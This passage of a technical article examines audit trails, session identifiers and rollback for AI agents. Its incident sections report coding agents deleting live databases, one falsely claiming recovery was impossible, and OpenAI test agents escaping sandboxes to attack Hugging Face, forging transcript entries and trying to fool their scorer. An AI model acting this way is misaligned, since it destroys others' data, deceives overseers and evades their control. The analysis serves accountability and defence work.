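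| Attestation | no | partly, if every action must pass through attested software | partly, since it identifies the software that wrote the record | no |
| Comparison with the airline's record | shows where the two differ | yes, for bookings with that airline | strong evidence of what reached the airline | no |

The last column is empty because all these mechanisms apply to events, and software can't observe the reason for a choice as an event. Some models write out their reasoning, but Shah and Kathrotia caution that a model may misreport why it acted. The Agent Flight Recorder doesn't record reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the form of the reasoning varies between models and versions, it can contain confidential material, and AI providers may forbid customers to log it.

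Their recorder instead has eight fields for each action: the action the model proposed, the safety checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the software, and the agent that delegated the task. If the agency had used it, the investigator could see which documents the agent had read before it proposed a search sorted by departure time. That would narrow down the possible reasons for the choice. A document about business travellers would be an obvious candidate, but the record wouldn't show that it caused the choice.

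Part of the explanation may lie in a decision by the agency's staff. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to help answer this kind of question. It has three layers: small programs that report events, an append-only store with a hash chain, and tools for auditors. The events include changes to a model's instructions and settings, as well as human decisions such as approving a new version or waiving a safety requirement. The trail records an owner and a stated reason for each decision. If a manager had told the agent the week before to prefer early departures, the trail could contain the change, the approval and the manager's name.

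The standard fields in this design identify a model, a dataset and a deployment (one installation of the model in live use), but not a session. An investigator could find out which settings applied on the day of the booking, but would need a session identifier in the free-form details to find the run. Ojewale and colleagues also state that audit trails make events traceable but do not explain what caused them, and that people must still use judgement to establish cause and responsibility.

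If the agency saved the complete prompt behind the search, an investigator could give it to the same model many times, with and without the suspected instruction, and count how often the model chose business class. This would be fairly good evidence of what influenced the choice, but the test works only while the prompt and that version of the model are available.

### What recording costs

A common estimate is that tamper-evident records take 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event. The figures come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, who measured five versions of their recorder on 10,000 simulated events:

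| Version | Median time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured records in a more compact encoding | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| The same with a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| The same with a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| The same with signed roots for the blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

The measurements show that the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to the 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes that a plain log takes. The paper's summary gives the totals, 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as what the system "adds", and Shah and Kathrotia repeat this mistake. Even 48 microseconds is negligible compared with the time a request to an airline takes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the software signs a root after every hundredth event, but it could do this in the background.

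Shah and Kathrotia estimate that, at 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand recorded events takes about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day take half a terabyte. They offer this only as an illustration, but their own software produced records of similar size, averaging 524 bytes, with median times between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds. The estimate covers fingerprints, labels and identifiers, but not full transcripts. An agent that works by looking at a screen needs far more space, since a thousand screenshots take hundreds of megabytes or more.

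Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an extra $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, which fluctuate. Larger batches cost less but leave more events unprotected. At one event per second, an attacker who takes over the computer could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history with batches of 100 events, or about 17 minutes with batches of 1,000.

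Reading old records can take much longer than writing new ones. In Jing's ledger, finding the oldest of 50,000 records took 676 milliseconds and finding a recent one took 164. After Jing changed the software to search from the end, recent records took under a millisecond, but the oldest still took 228 milliseconds, and auditors usually want old records. Jing estimates that an agent making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 records within a month or two, and recommends adding an index or splitting the ledger into smaller files.

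### When the provider deletes the conversation

Storage is cheap, so cost is rarely a good reason to delete these records. AI providers still delete session content, partly because customers ask them to. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a security blog, OpenAI's published default for its API is to keep content for 30 days. OpenAI keeps nothing for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement.

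Thirty days can be too short even for a simple complaint. Suppose the user's agent runs on OpenAI's API and booked the flight on 7 October. The user falls ill on 10 November, two days before departure, tries to cancel and only then learns that the ticket is non-cancellable. Under the default, OpenAI's copy of the conversation expired on 6 November. The company that built the agent has its own copy only if it decided to save one.

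Darinor advises such companies to save every prompt and its fingerprint before sending the prompt to the model. The agent's software should have a credential that lets it add records to the store but not read, change or delete them. A hijacked agent then can't change or delete the saved records, although the company's own administrators still could.

Even after the conversation is gone, the session identifier agency-run-5521 still connects the three bookings if it appears in the logs of the airline, the hotel and the hire-car firm. The user's AI provider may also know which account the session belonged to. But once every copy of the message is gone, an auditor can't use any identifier to recover the word "cheap".

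If the AI provider registered a fingerprint of the conversation and the user exported the chat before the deletion, an auditor can hash the export and compare the result with the fingerprint. A match is strong evidence that the user hasn't edited the chat. The export has to be identical to the last character, so the provider would need to offer it in the same format that it used for the fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the conversation from the fingerprint alone. Encrypted records can also become unrecoverable. Owners who lose their private key in Sello permanently lose access to all their past receipts, even though the receipts are still in the log.

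## Undoing what an agent did

Once an investigator has traced the business-class ticket to a mistake by the agency's agent, the user will want to undo the purchase. Engineers use the word "rollback" for three different operations:

- *Restoring the agent's state* returns its prompt, history and memory to an earlier point.
- *Restoring a snapshot* replaces a database or a set of files with a copy saved earlier.
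- *Compensation* offsets an effect in another company's system with a new action, such as a refund.

Only compensation can change anything at the airline. An identifier can't make an action reversible, but it selects what to undo:

| Operation | Result in the flight example | What an identifier selects |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the agent's state | The agent's history no longer contains the booking, but the ticket still exists | the session and the point to return to |
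| Restoring a snapshot | The agency's customer database goes back to last night's copy | the later changes that came from the agent |
| Compensation | The airline cancels the ticket, if it agrees to | the booking to cancel |

Shah and Kathrotia also suggest that when an agent's software restores an earlier state, it should record which outside effects remain. Otherwise, the agency's agent could buy a second ticket because its history would not show the first.

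Restoring a snapshot can undo too much. Suppose the agency's agent mistakenly changes the prices of 40 hotel rooms in the agency's own database. The staff notice two hours later, after customers have made 300 new bookings. Last night's snapshot has the right prices but none of those bookings. If the database's log includes a session identifier with each change, an administrator can reverse only the agent's 40 changes. The agency must still decide what to do about customers who booked at a wrong price.

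### Transactions and sagas

Within a single database, a transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. When the airline sells a seat, its database marks the seat as taken and creates a ticket. If the program crashes between the two steps, the database discards the first, so the seat isn't left marked as taken without a ticket.

Two-phase commit extends this to several systems. A coordinator first checks whether each system can make its change. Each system that can keeps the change ready, and usually locks the data involved, until the coordinator instructs all of them to go ahead or stop. If the agency coordinated a trip this way, the airline would have to hold a seat until the hotel and the car-hire firm had replied. If the agency's server failed during that wait, the seat could stay blocked.

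Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that long-running transactions and transactions that compete for the same data can cause severe slowdowns and cascading rollbacks, in which undoing one transaction forces the system to undo others. Companies also have little reason to let another firm's agent lock their stock.

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. It divides a long piece of work into small transactions that each finish at once, and pairs each with a compensating action. In an example from Perera and colleagues, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, so the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

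Steps are undone in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agency charges a card and then issues a ticket, it may have to cancel the ticket before the payment service allows a refund.

Unlike a transaction, a saga lets other people see and act on its unfinished work. If an agent books the last seat on a flight at 10:02 and cancels at 10:05, the cancellation doesn't help a traveller who bought a worse flight at 10:04 because the seat was taken.

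Each compensating action needs the right identifier and permission to run. In the example from Perera and colleagues, the tool that cancels a flight needs the confirmation reference that the booking tool returned. The agency's credential in the flight example covers only "flights.book" and expires at 10:30, so the agency can't use it to cancel anything at noon. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, therefore treats every compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found none that tested whether an agent can undo a tool's effects after its authority has lapsed. Only 27 included any way to roll back.

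### How an idempotency key prevents a second charge

Suppose that the agency's software asks a payment service to charge the user's card €940 for the flight, but the reply gets lost and the software tries again. The idempotency key prevents a second charge only if both attempts use the same one:

| Time | Event | Same key on both attempts | New key on the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | The first request arrives | The service charges €940 and stores the key with the result | The service charges €940 and stores the key with the result |
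| 10:02:01 | The reply gets lost | | |
| 10:02:31 | The second request arrives | The service finds the key and returns the stored result | The service charges another €940 |
| | Total charged | €940 | €1,880 |

The service has to save the key and its record of the charge in one transaction. If it recorded the charge and crashed before it saved the key, the second attempt would cause a second charge.

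Agents make this harder because both the model and the software around it can retry. If a tool call returns "connection lost" and the model makes another, software that generates a key for each call will give the retry a new key. The same can happen if the software restores the session to a point before the payment. It's safer to derive the key from the booking, for example "charge for booking-88310", and to store it outside the state that the software restores.

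Xu and colleagues, whose work Shah and Kathrotia cite, studied a similar fault with approvals. When an agent replanned, retried or resumed after a crash, it could act on a single user approval several times, because each attempt received a new single-use token. To prevent this, the token issuer had to keep a permanent count of how often the agent had used each approval.

Refunds need idempotency keys too. If the reply to a refund request gets lost and the agency tries again with a new key, it may pay the user back twice.

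### Erasable, compensable and permanent effects

Suppose that after the booking, the user's agent adds the trip to the user's calendar and emails the flight details to a colleague in Porto. The request for a cheap flight has now had four effects. An effect is erasable if someone can delete it, compensable if a new action can offset it, and permanent if neither is possible.

| Effect | Type | Best remedy | What others may have done because of it |
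|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | erasable | delete it | A client saw that the user was busy and moved a meeting |
| Card charge of €940 | compensable | refund it, which leaves two entries on the statement | The bank charged an overdraft fee |
| Non-cancellable ticket | permanent under its terms | ask the airline for an exception | The agency's agent reserved a hotel room for the same dates |
| Email to the colleague | permanent | send a correction | The colleague bought a train ticket to Lisbon |

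The charge and the ticket need separate remedies. If the agency admits its mistake and refunds the €940 from its own money, the user is no worse off, but the ticket still exists.

*POLAR* (2026) cites a stricter definition from classical planning research, where an action is reversible only if some sequence of further actions restores the state that existed before it. By that standard, deleting the calendar entry doesn't reverse the action once the client has moved the meeting.

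*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly classifies actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable before an agent takes them, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Under such a rule, the agency's agent could have booked a refundable seat with its ordinary permission but would have needed explicit authorisation for the non-cancellable ticket. That requirement would probably have helped the user more than any identifier, provided that whoever gave the authorisation looked at the fare.

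*Always-On Agents* recommends that every outside effect carry a reference to the records that justified it, so that if a record turns out to be wrong, an investigator can list the effects that followed from it. In the flight example, the faulty record is the fare search sorted by departure time, and the parent identifiers lead from it to the plane ticket. But they stop at the email. The colleague bought the train ticket without an agent and no log connects it to the flight, so someone has to ask the colleague about it.

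### Why a session identifier selects the wrong actions

Undoing a mistake by reversing everything with the same session identifier can also reverse actions the user still wants. Suppose the user also asked for a hotel and a hire car in the same conversation, and one run of the agency's agent, agency-run-5521, booked both. The user only wants a cheaper flight to Lisbon at about the same time, so they still need the hotel and the car.

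| Identifier used for the search | What it finds | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| agency-run-5521 | flight, hotel and hire car | The agency cancels a hotel and a car that the user still needs, and misses the calendar entry and the email |
| trace-f19 | flight, calendar entry and email | The search misses the hotel and the car, because those requests began new traces |
| booking-88310 | flight | The search misses everything else |

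Reversing everything under a session identifier can undo too much, because one session can contain several unrelated requests. If the agency used a single identifier for a container that served forty travellers, the reversal would cancel other people's trips. It would also miss the actions of the user's agent, which wrote the email and ran under a different session identifier at another company.

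A better approach is to start from the faulty action, follow the links to whatever depended on it, and decide what to do about each effect separately. For example, if the cheaper flight lands two days later, the hotel booking has to change. The links show that the hotel booking depended on the flight, but the user must decide whether to keep the hotel.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that when several agents change the same data in turn, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. For example, if a second agent has already discounted the user's hotel because the flight was expensive, cancelling only the flight leaves a discount that is no longer justified.

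### Systems that undo an agent's actions

*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let users check an agent's actions after the agent had taken them. It combined a way to undo actions with damage confinement, which limits how much harm an agent can do. Users don't have to approve every step in advance, but the approach is a poor fit for actions that can't be undone, such as sending emails or buying non-cancellable tickets.

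A year later, *SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, applied sagas to groups of agents. It pairs each operation with a compensating action. A language model plans the whole task, including these actions, before the work starts. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

Perera and colleagues, who work at the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart, argue that this relies too heavily on the model. Their system, RAC, works alongside an existing agent and logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC takes these steps:

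1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that fails, it asks a model for an alternative tool.
3. If that fails too, it goes back through the log and compensates for every completed call.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can plan its next step.

RAC first looks for compensating actions in the developer's settings and then in the tool descriptions. For example, a developer can add a line to the description of book_flight that names cancel_flight as its opposite. If neither source names a compensating action, RAC uses a model to identify one.

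In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. To succeed, it had to cancel the first two bookings. The researchers ran each system three times with each of two models:

| System | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent with instructions for recovery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
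| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues tested a modified version of SagaLLM because the published code failed. The failures are more informative, since even RAC finished none of its three runs with the model that the researchers considered more advanced. RAC did better on easier tasks. In simulated airline customer-service cases, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded in 97% of runs, while the ordinary agent succeeded in 82%.

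RAC's design also has the two faults of a search by session identifier. It undoes too much because it compensates for every completed call and can't undo only part of a task. This counted as correct in the test, but two of three unrelated travellers might have preferred to keep their flights. RAC also undoes too little, because it treats any tool without a known compensating action as having no lasting effect. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless commands such as printing text wouldn't cause errors. But under this rule RAC could skip the email to the colleague and still report a complete rollback.

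Other systems avoid some of this by delaying actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes a private copy of local files, while messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, the software checks all of it against the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules, then either releases everything or discards everything.

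In one example from Cordon, an agent reads an error log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they could leak the key. Cordon tracks the connection between the log and the message and can stop the message before it is sent.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks with a risk of this kind. Without protection, the agent broke a rule in all 45. Existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Discarding local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Cordon can't retract messages that have already left the outbox and can only record them for later compensation. Chen and colleagues also chose the tasks themselves, so Cordon would probably stop a smaller share of violations on unfamiliar tasks.

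An outbox could have held the order for the business-class ticket until a check found the missing condition, "cheapest". But an agent often needs the result of an outside action to continue. It can't put a booking number in an email until the airline confirms the booking, so some actions have to leave the outbox early.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays actions that can wait, allows reversible outside actions but compensates for them if the task fails, and blocks irreversible ones until the task is ready to commit. It also waits until no earlier conflicting action by another agent can still arrive. Mohammadi and colleagues report that this stops irreversible actions from running too early if they are classified correctly. If a developer marked book_flight as reversible because most of an airline's fares are refundable, the agent could still buy a non-cancellable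 ticket before the task was ready to commit.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets a more ambitious goal. It defines an agent's task as a series of steps that either meets all its conditions or is undone so that no invalid side effects remain. Software can achieve this for database changes, but if the agent has emailed the wrong flight details, the best it can do is send a correction.

### The Replit deletion

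In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosted the application. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent deleted the live database. According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without authorisation and had "destroyed months of work in seconds."

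When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune reported that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option.

The agent's answer also contradicted Replit's documentation. According to a passage quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers database changes, the user's edits and the AI conversation. One command therefore restored both the agent's state and a snapshot of the data. This was convenient for Lemkin, but other users may lose their own recent work. They may also lose the conversation that explains what went wrong, so it would be wise to save a copy of it first.

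Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. An agent's claim that data is gone is therefore weak evidence, and the user should check with the company that stores the data.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, and the company Railway hosted its database. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of that database to 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what happened. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working on a test version of the software. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using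 an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume contained the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups seemed to be gone as well. Railway's documentation included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

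The old copy didn't match the records held by other companies. Stripe continued to bill customers who had joined in the previous three months, but their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. A shared transaction identifier in each booking and payment would have made matching these records easier, though it couldn't have recovered details that only the deleted database contained.

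On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Railway explained that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that it also kept separate disaster backups at another site (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). PocketOS presumably then had to combine the recovered data with any bookings its customers had made since the deletion.

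Railway's website already let customers cancel a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent had used an API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, so customers can undo a deletion during that time even if no one knows which agent made it. The request contained the volume's identifier, so finding what to restore wouldn't have required a session identifier. A session identifier could have helped Crane find the run that sent the request, but he already knew which agent was responsible.

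*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a production that reportedly lost months of editing after an agent gained access to its server.

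## How agents were traced in the incidents of 2026

Crane knew which agent had deleted PocketOS's database because his company was using the agent. Tracing an agent is harder for a victim with no connection to whoever runs it. In July 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It took nine days from the first confirmed loss of internal data to discover that the agents were OpenAI's.

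### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. They ran in sandboxes, closed computer environments that should have had no access to the internet. The table combines dates from the technical report OpenAI published in August, from Hugging Face, and from outside investigators.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
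| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its data |
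| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert points to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the attacker as an autonomous agent system but says the company didn't know which model powered it. It might have been a jailbroken commercial model or a freely available one without restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) imagines the same attack by a Chinese company's model and concludes that it would have been an international crisis, so a wrong guess during those five days could have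 had serious consequences.

### How the companies made the match

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion.

Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. The companies identified the agents from a stolen password, a storage account and a hostname, none of which was meant to identify agents.

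OpenAI, as a customer of the victim, had already asked about the attack several days before either of them knew that OpenAI's agents had caused it. OpenAI dates this enquiry to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July.

It is unclear when Hugging Face's staff found the hostname, or whether they recognised it as OpenAI's. If they had it by 16 July, their records already contained a clue to the operator, but they had no way to look the operator up. The address in a Web Bot Auth signature is meant to solve this problem by leading to whoever publishes the agent's keys.

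### The records on each side

Hugging Face had a log of the attackers' actions, with more than 17,000 events. Its staff used AI agents to analyse the log and reconstructed the attack in hours, which they say would normally have taken days. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands, so they used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers.

Schneier quotes a figure of about 17,600 actions from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026). Hugging Face recovered these actions from some of the agents' logs, which it retrieved from an outside sandbox, so the true total may be higher.

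OpenAI had the rest of the evidence: the agents' instructions, tool calls and written reasoning. In late July it invited two staff members of METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine this material. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised on an internal server. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

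The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. These records had several gaps:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so they estimated them.
- Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.
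- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. In these, the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another.

The investigators couldn't rule out subtle falsified calls, though the ones they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different logs. If an agent could interfere with the software that ran its commands, an auditor shouldn't rely on the transcript alone to establish what it did. A hash chain wouldn't have revealed the falsified calls, because the entries were already false when the software wrote them.

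The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Both groups had access to the agents' reasoning and still disagreed, so tracing the attack to the right session would not have settled the question.

### Finding 700 agents among tens of thousands

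OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and searched their transcripts to find the relevant ones. It first selected about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of the steps in the intrusion. A later search for the address of the message board produced 1,196 transcripts.

If Hugging Face's log had contained a session identifier for each request, OpenAI could have looked up the transcripts directly and matched each event to the agent that caused it without estimating times. This is probably the clearest benefit session identifiers would have had in this case, although it would have come after the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack.

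The agents chose their own names. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a second agent with the same task took a similar name. Wijk and colleagues first thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project, and only learned on their third visit that it was an agent. Some agents impersonated others on the message board, and the agents eventually devised a way to sign their messages cryptographically.

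A session identifier would also not have shown that the idea of attacking Hugging Face came from other agents. An investigator who followed one from Hugging Face's log would have reached an agent whose original instructions were to use only a specific flaw in a test program. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that originated with the second PHASEONE agent, directly or through other agents.

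Chan and colleagues' ancestor links don't cover agents that start separately and then recruit each other. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct such recruitment only by finding out which agents wrote and read each message. Kühlewind and Birkholz's interaction records could have included these messages only if the agents had used a channel that the provider recorded.

### What an identifier could have changed

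Nobody has tested an identifier under these conditions, so the following estimates are inferences from the dates.

If every request had carried an identifier naming OpenAI and the session, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI on 13 July, while it was locking the agents out. This would have brought attribution forward by up to a week.

It would probably not have prevented much of the damage at Hugging Face. The agents went from running their first commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. Many of them then stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

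On 19 July, agents in a separate test run took over parts of OpenAI's own systems using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym within hours of that day's alert. If it had started on 13 July, this second intrusion would probably not have happened.

For this purpose, the part of the identifier that names the system would have been enough. OpenAI had to stop the whole test because about 700 agents were involved, and it would have had to do so even with a list of sessions.

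The requests probably would not have had an identifier. OpenAI didn't intend these agents to contact outside services, so it had little reason to label their requests. The agents also used Hugging Face users' credentials, 14 of which they had found in a public dataset, so a log that recorded only the account would have pointed to those users instead of the agents.

Hugging Face also could not have relied on the agents to identify themselves. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive people. Still, an identifier that the agent could edit would have been weak evidence.

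### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's records offered an earlier chance to intervene than Hugging Face's logs did. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using an internal server as a message board. But the staff on call advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the run.

OpenAI responded more strongly to the alert of 5 July, taking the server offline, withdrawing the agents' credentials and rebuilding the server. But the incident response leaders didn't realise at the time that agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

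A session identifier would have made little difference on either date. The July attack wouldn't have taken place if OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped. OpenAI had evidence of dangerous behaviour for two weeks before the attack, and the delay was in deciding what to do about it. There was a separate delay after the attack, when Hugging Face needed a week to learn whose agents were responsible.

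OpenAI's planned changes mostly address its own delay. It wants automated monitors to read the agents' reasoning and actions and to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI claims its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it is judging in hindsight, about a known attack. The outside investigators didn't assess the company's remedies.

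### Activity that outsiders discovered

OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its agents had also used a Hugging Face user's exposed token on 13 May to look for a file it needed for a training task. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents had taken over two accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers starting on 13 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026).

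Researchers who reviewed his evidence said the activity looked like an attempt to test the network for weaknesses, though they found no sign that it had succeeded. Two outside experts agreed that the agents were OpenAI's because the activity matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Matching behaviour is weaker evidence than a signed identifier, since another company's agents, or a person imitating OpenAI's, might behave similarly.

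The activity went unreported for almost four months. An identifier in the requests would have let Hugging Face or the researcher confirm the source at once, but only after someone noticed the files. OpenAI may also have had the relevant records from the start. Its chronology includes logged requests to Hugging Face from 26 May, when agents used several exposed tokens, so at least for that day the delay was in reviewing the logs.

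The RubyGems case may be a better argument for identifiers. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI's employees learned of their AI's role in malicious activity on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, only through the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group. If that is right, with a signed identifier in the site's logs, RubyGems' staff could have known whom to contact, and OpenAI could have looked up the session. As in July, this assumes that the agents' requests would have included the identifier.

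### Medicare, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

In Australia, an agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The government received notice 12 weeks later, on 10 September. An identifier visible to the portal's staff could have shortened the delay considerably if they had noticed the access but couldn't tell who was behind it. If they hadn't noticed the access, the identifier would have gone unread in a log. An operator that already had a record of its agent's access could have found that record and notified the government without any identifier on the portal's side.

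An investigator can't tell from the two dates alone which of these explanations is right. They would also need to know when the operator first recorded the access and when one of its employees first understood what the record meant. A long gap between those two events would suggest slow review, and a long gap between the second event and 10 September would suggest slow reporting.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached other organisations' systems. Anthropic ran the agents and was able to connect the breaches to them, presumably through its own logs. An identifier in the agents' requests would have been most useful to an organisation that detected an intruder before Anthropic contacted it. An organisation that first heard of its breach from Anthropic would have used the identifier mainly to find the agent's other actions in its logs. As with OpenAI's tests, the requests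 would probably not have carried an identifier if nobody expected the agents to reach real systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contained an incident in one of its own tests within an hour. An identifier visible to outside services is unlikely to have made this much faster, because people who watch their own test as it runs don't need an affected service to tell them which agent is responsible. An identifier might still have helped an affected service find the agent's requests afterwards.

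### Identifiers attached by the network

Because an agent can omit or alter an identifier, the AI provider's network could attach it instead. The agent's requests would leave through a gateway, a machine that the agent can't control. The gateway would work like this:

1. It determines which sandbox the request came from and looks up the session running there.
2. It removes any session identifier that the agent has written into the request.
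3. It adds the correct identifier and signs the request.
4. It keeps its own record of the request.

Even without the identifier, the gateway's record of what left the network would have been useful in July. When an agent falsified a tool call in its transcript, an investigator could have compared the transcript with that record.

Most web requests are encrypted, so the gateway would have to decrypt each one to add anything to it. A simpler option is to give each session its own outgoing network address and record which session used each address. The service would see only the address, but the provider could look up the session if the service reported that address.

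OpenAI already had part of what this requires. Its research system gave each run a separate environment, and its network controls were meant to address risks including "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". Since the attack, OpenAI has tightened its gateways and added monitoring, but its published plan doesn't include an identifier for outside services.

In a sandboxed test where the agent has no permission to use the internet, a gateway that recognises the agent's request should block it instead of labelling it. Labels are more useful for agents that are allowed to go online. The agent that used an exposed token on 13 May had internet access through a service that OpenAI controlled, so a gateway could have labelled its requests.

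In July, much of the traffic took other routes. The table gives a rough judgement of whether an identifier attached by OpenAI's network would have reached Hugging Face by those routes, based on OpenAI's description of them.

| Where the request came from | Would the identifier have arrived? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's service for controlled web access | Yes, if the gateway covered it |
| An internal OpenAI server that many agents shared | It could have named OpenAI, but the session only if the server passed that on |
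| An outside website that made the request for the agent | Probably not, because the website sends a new request of its own |
| A compromised customer environment at Modal, a cloud company | No |
| A program the agents had placed on Hugging Face's own machines | No |

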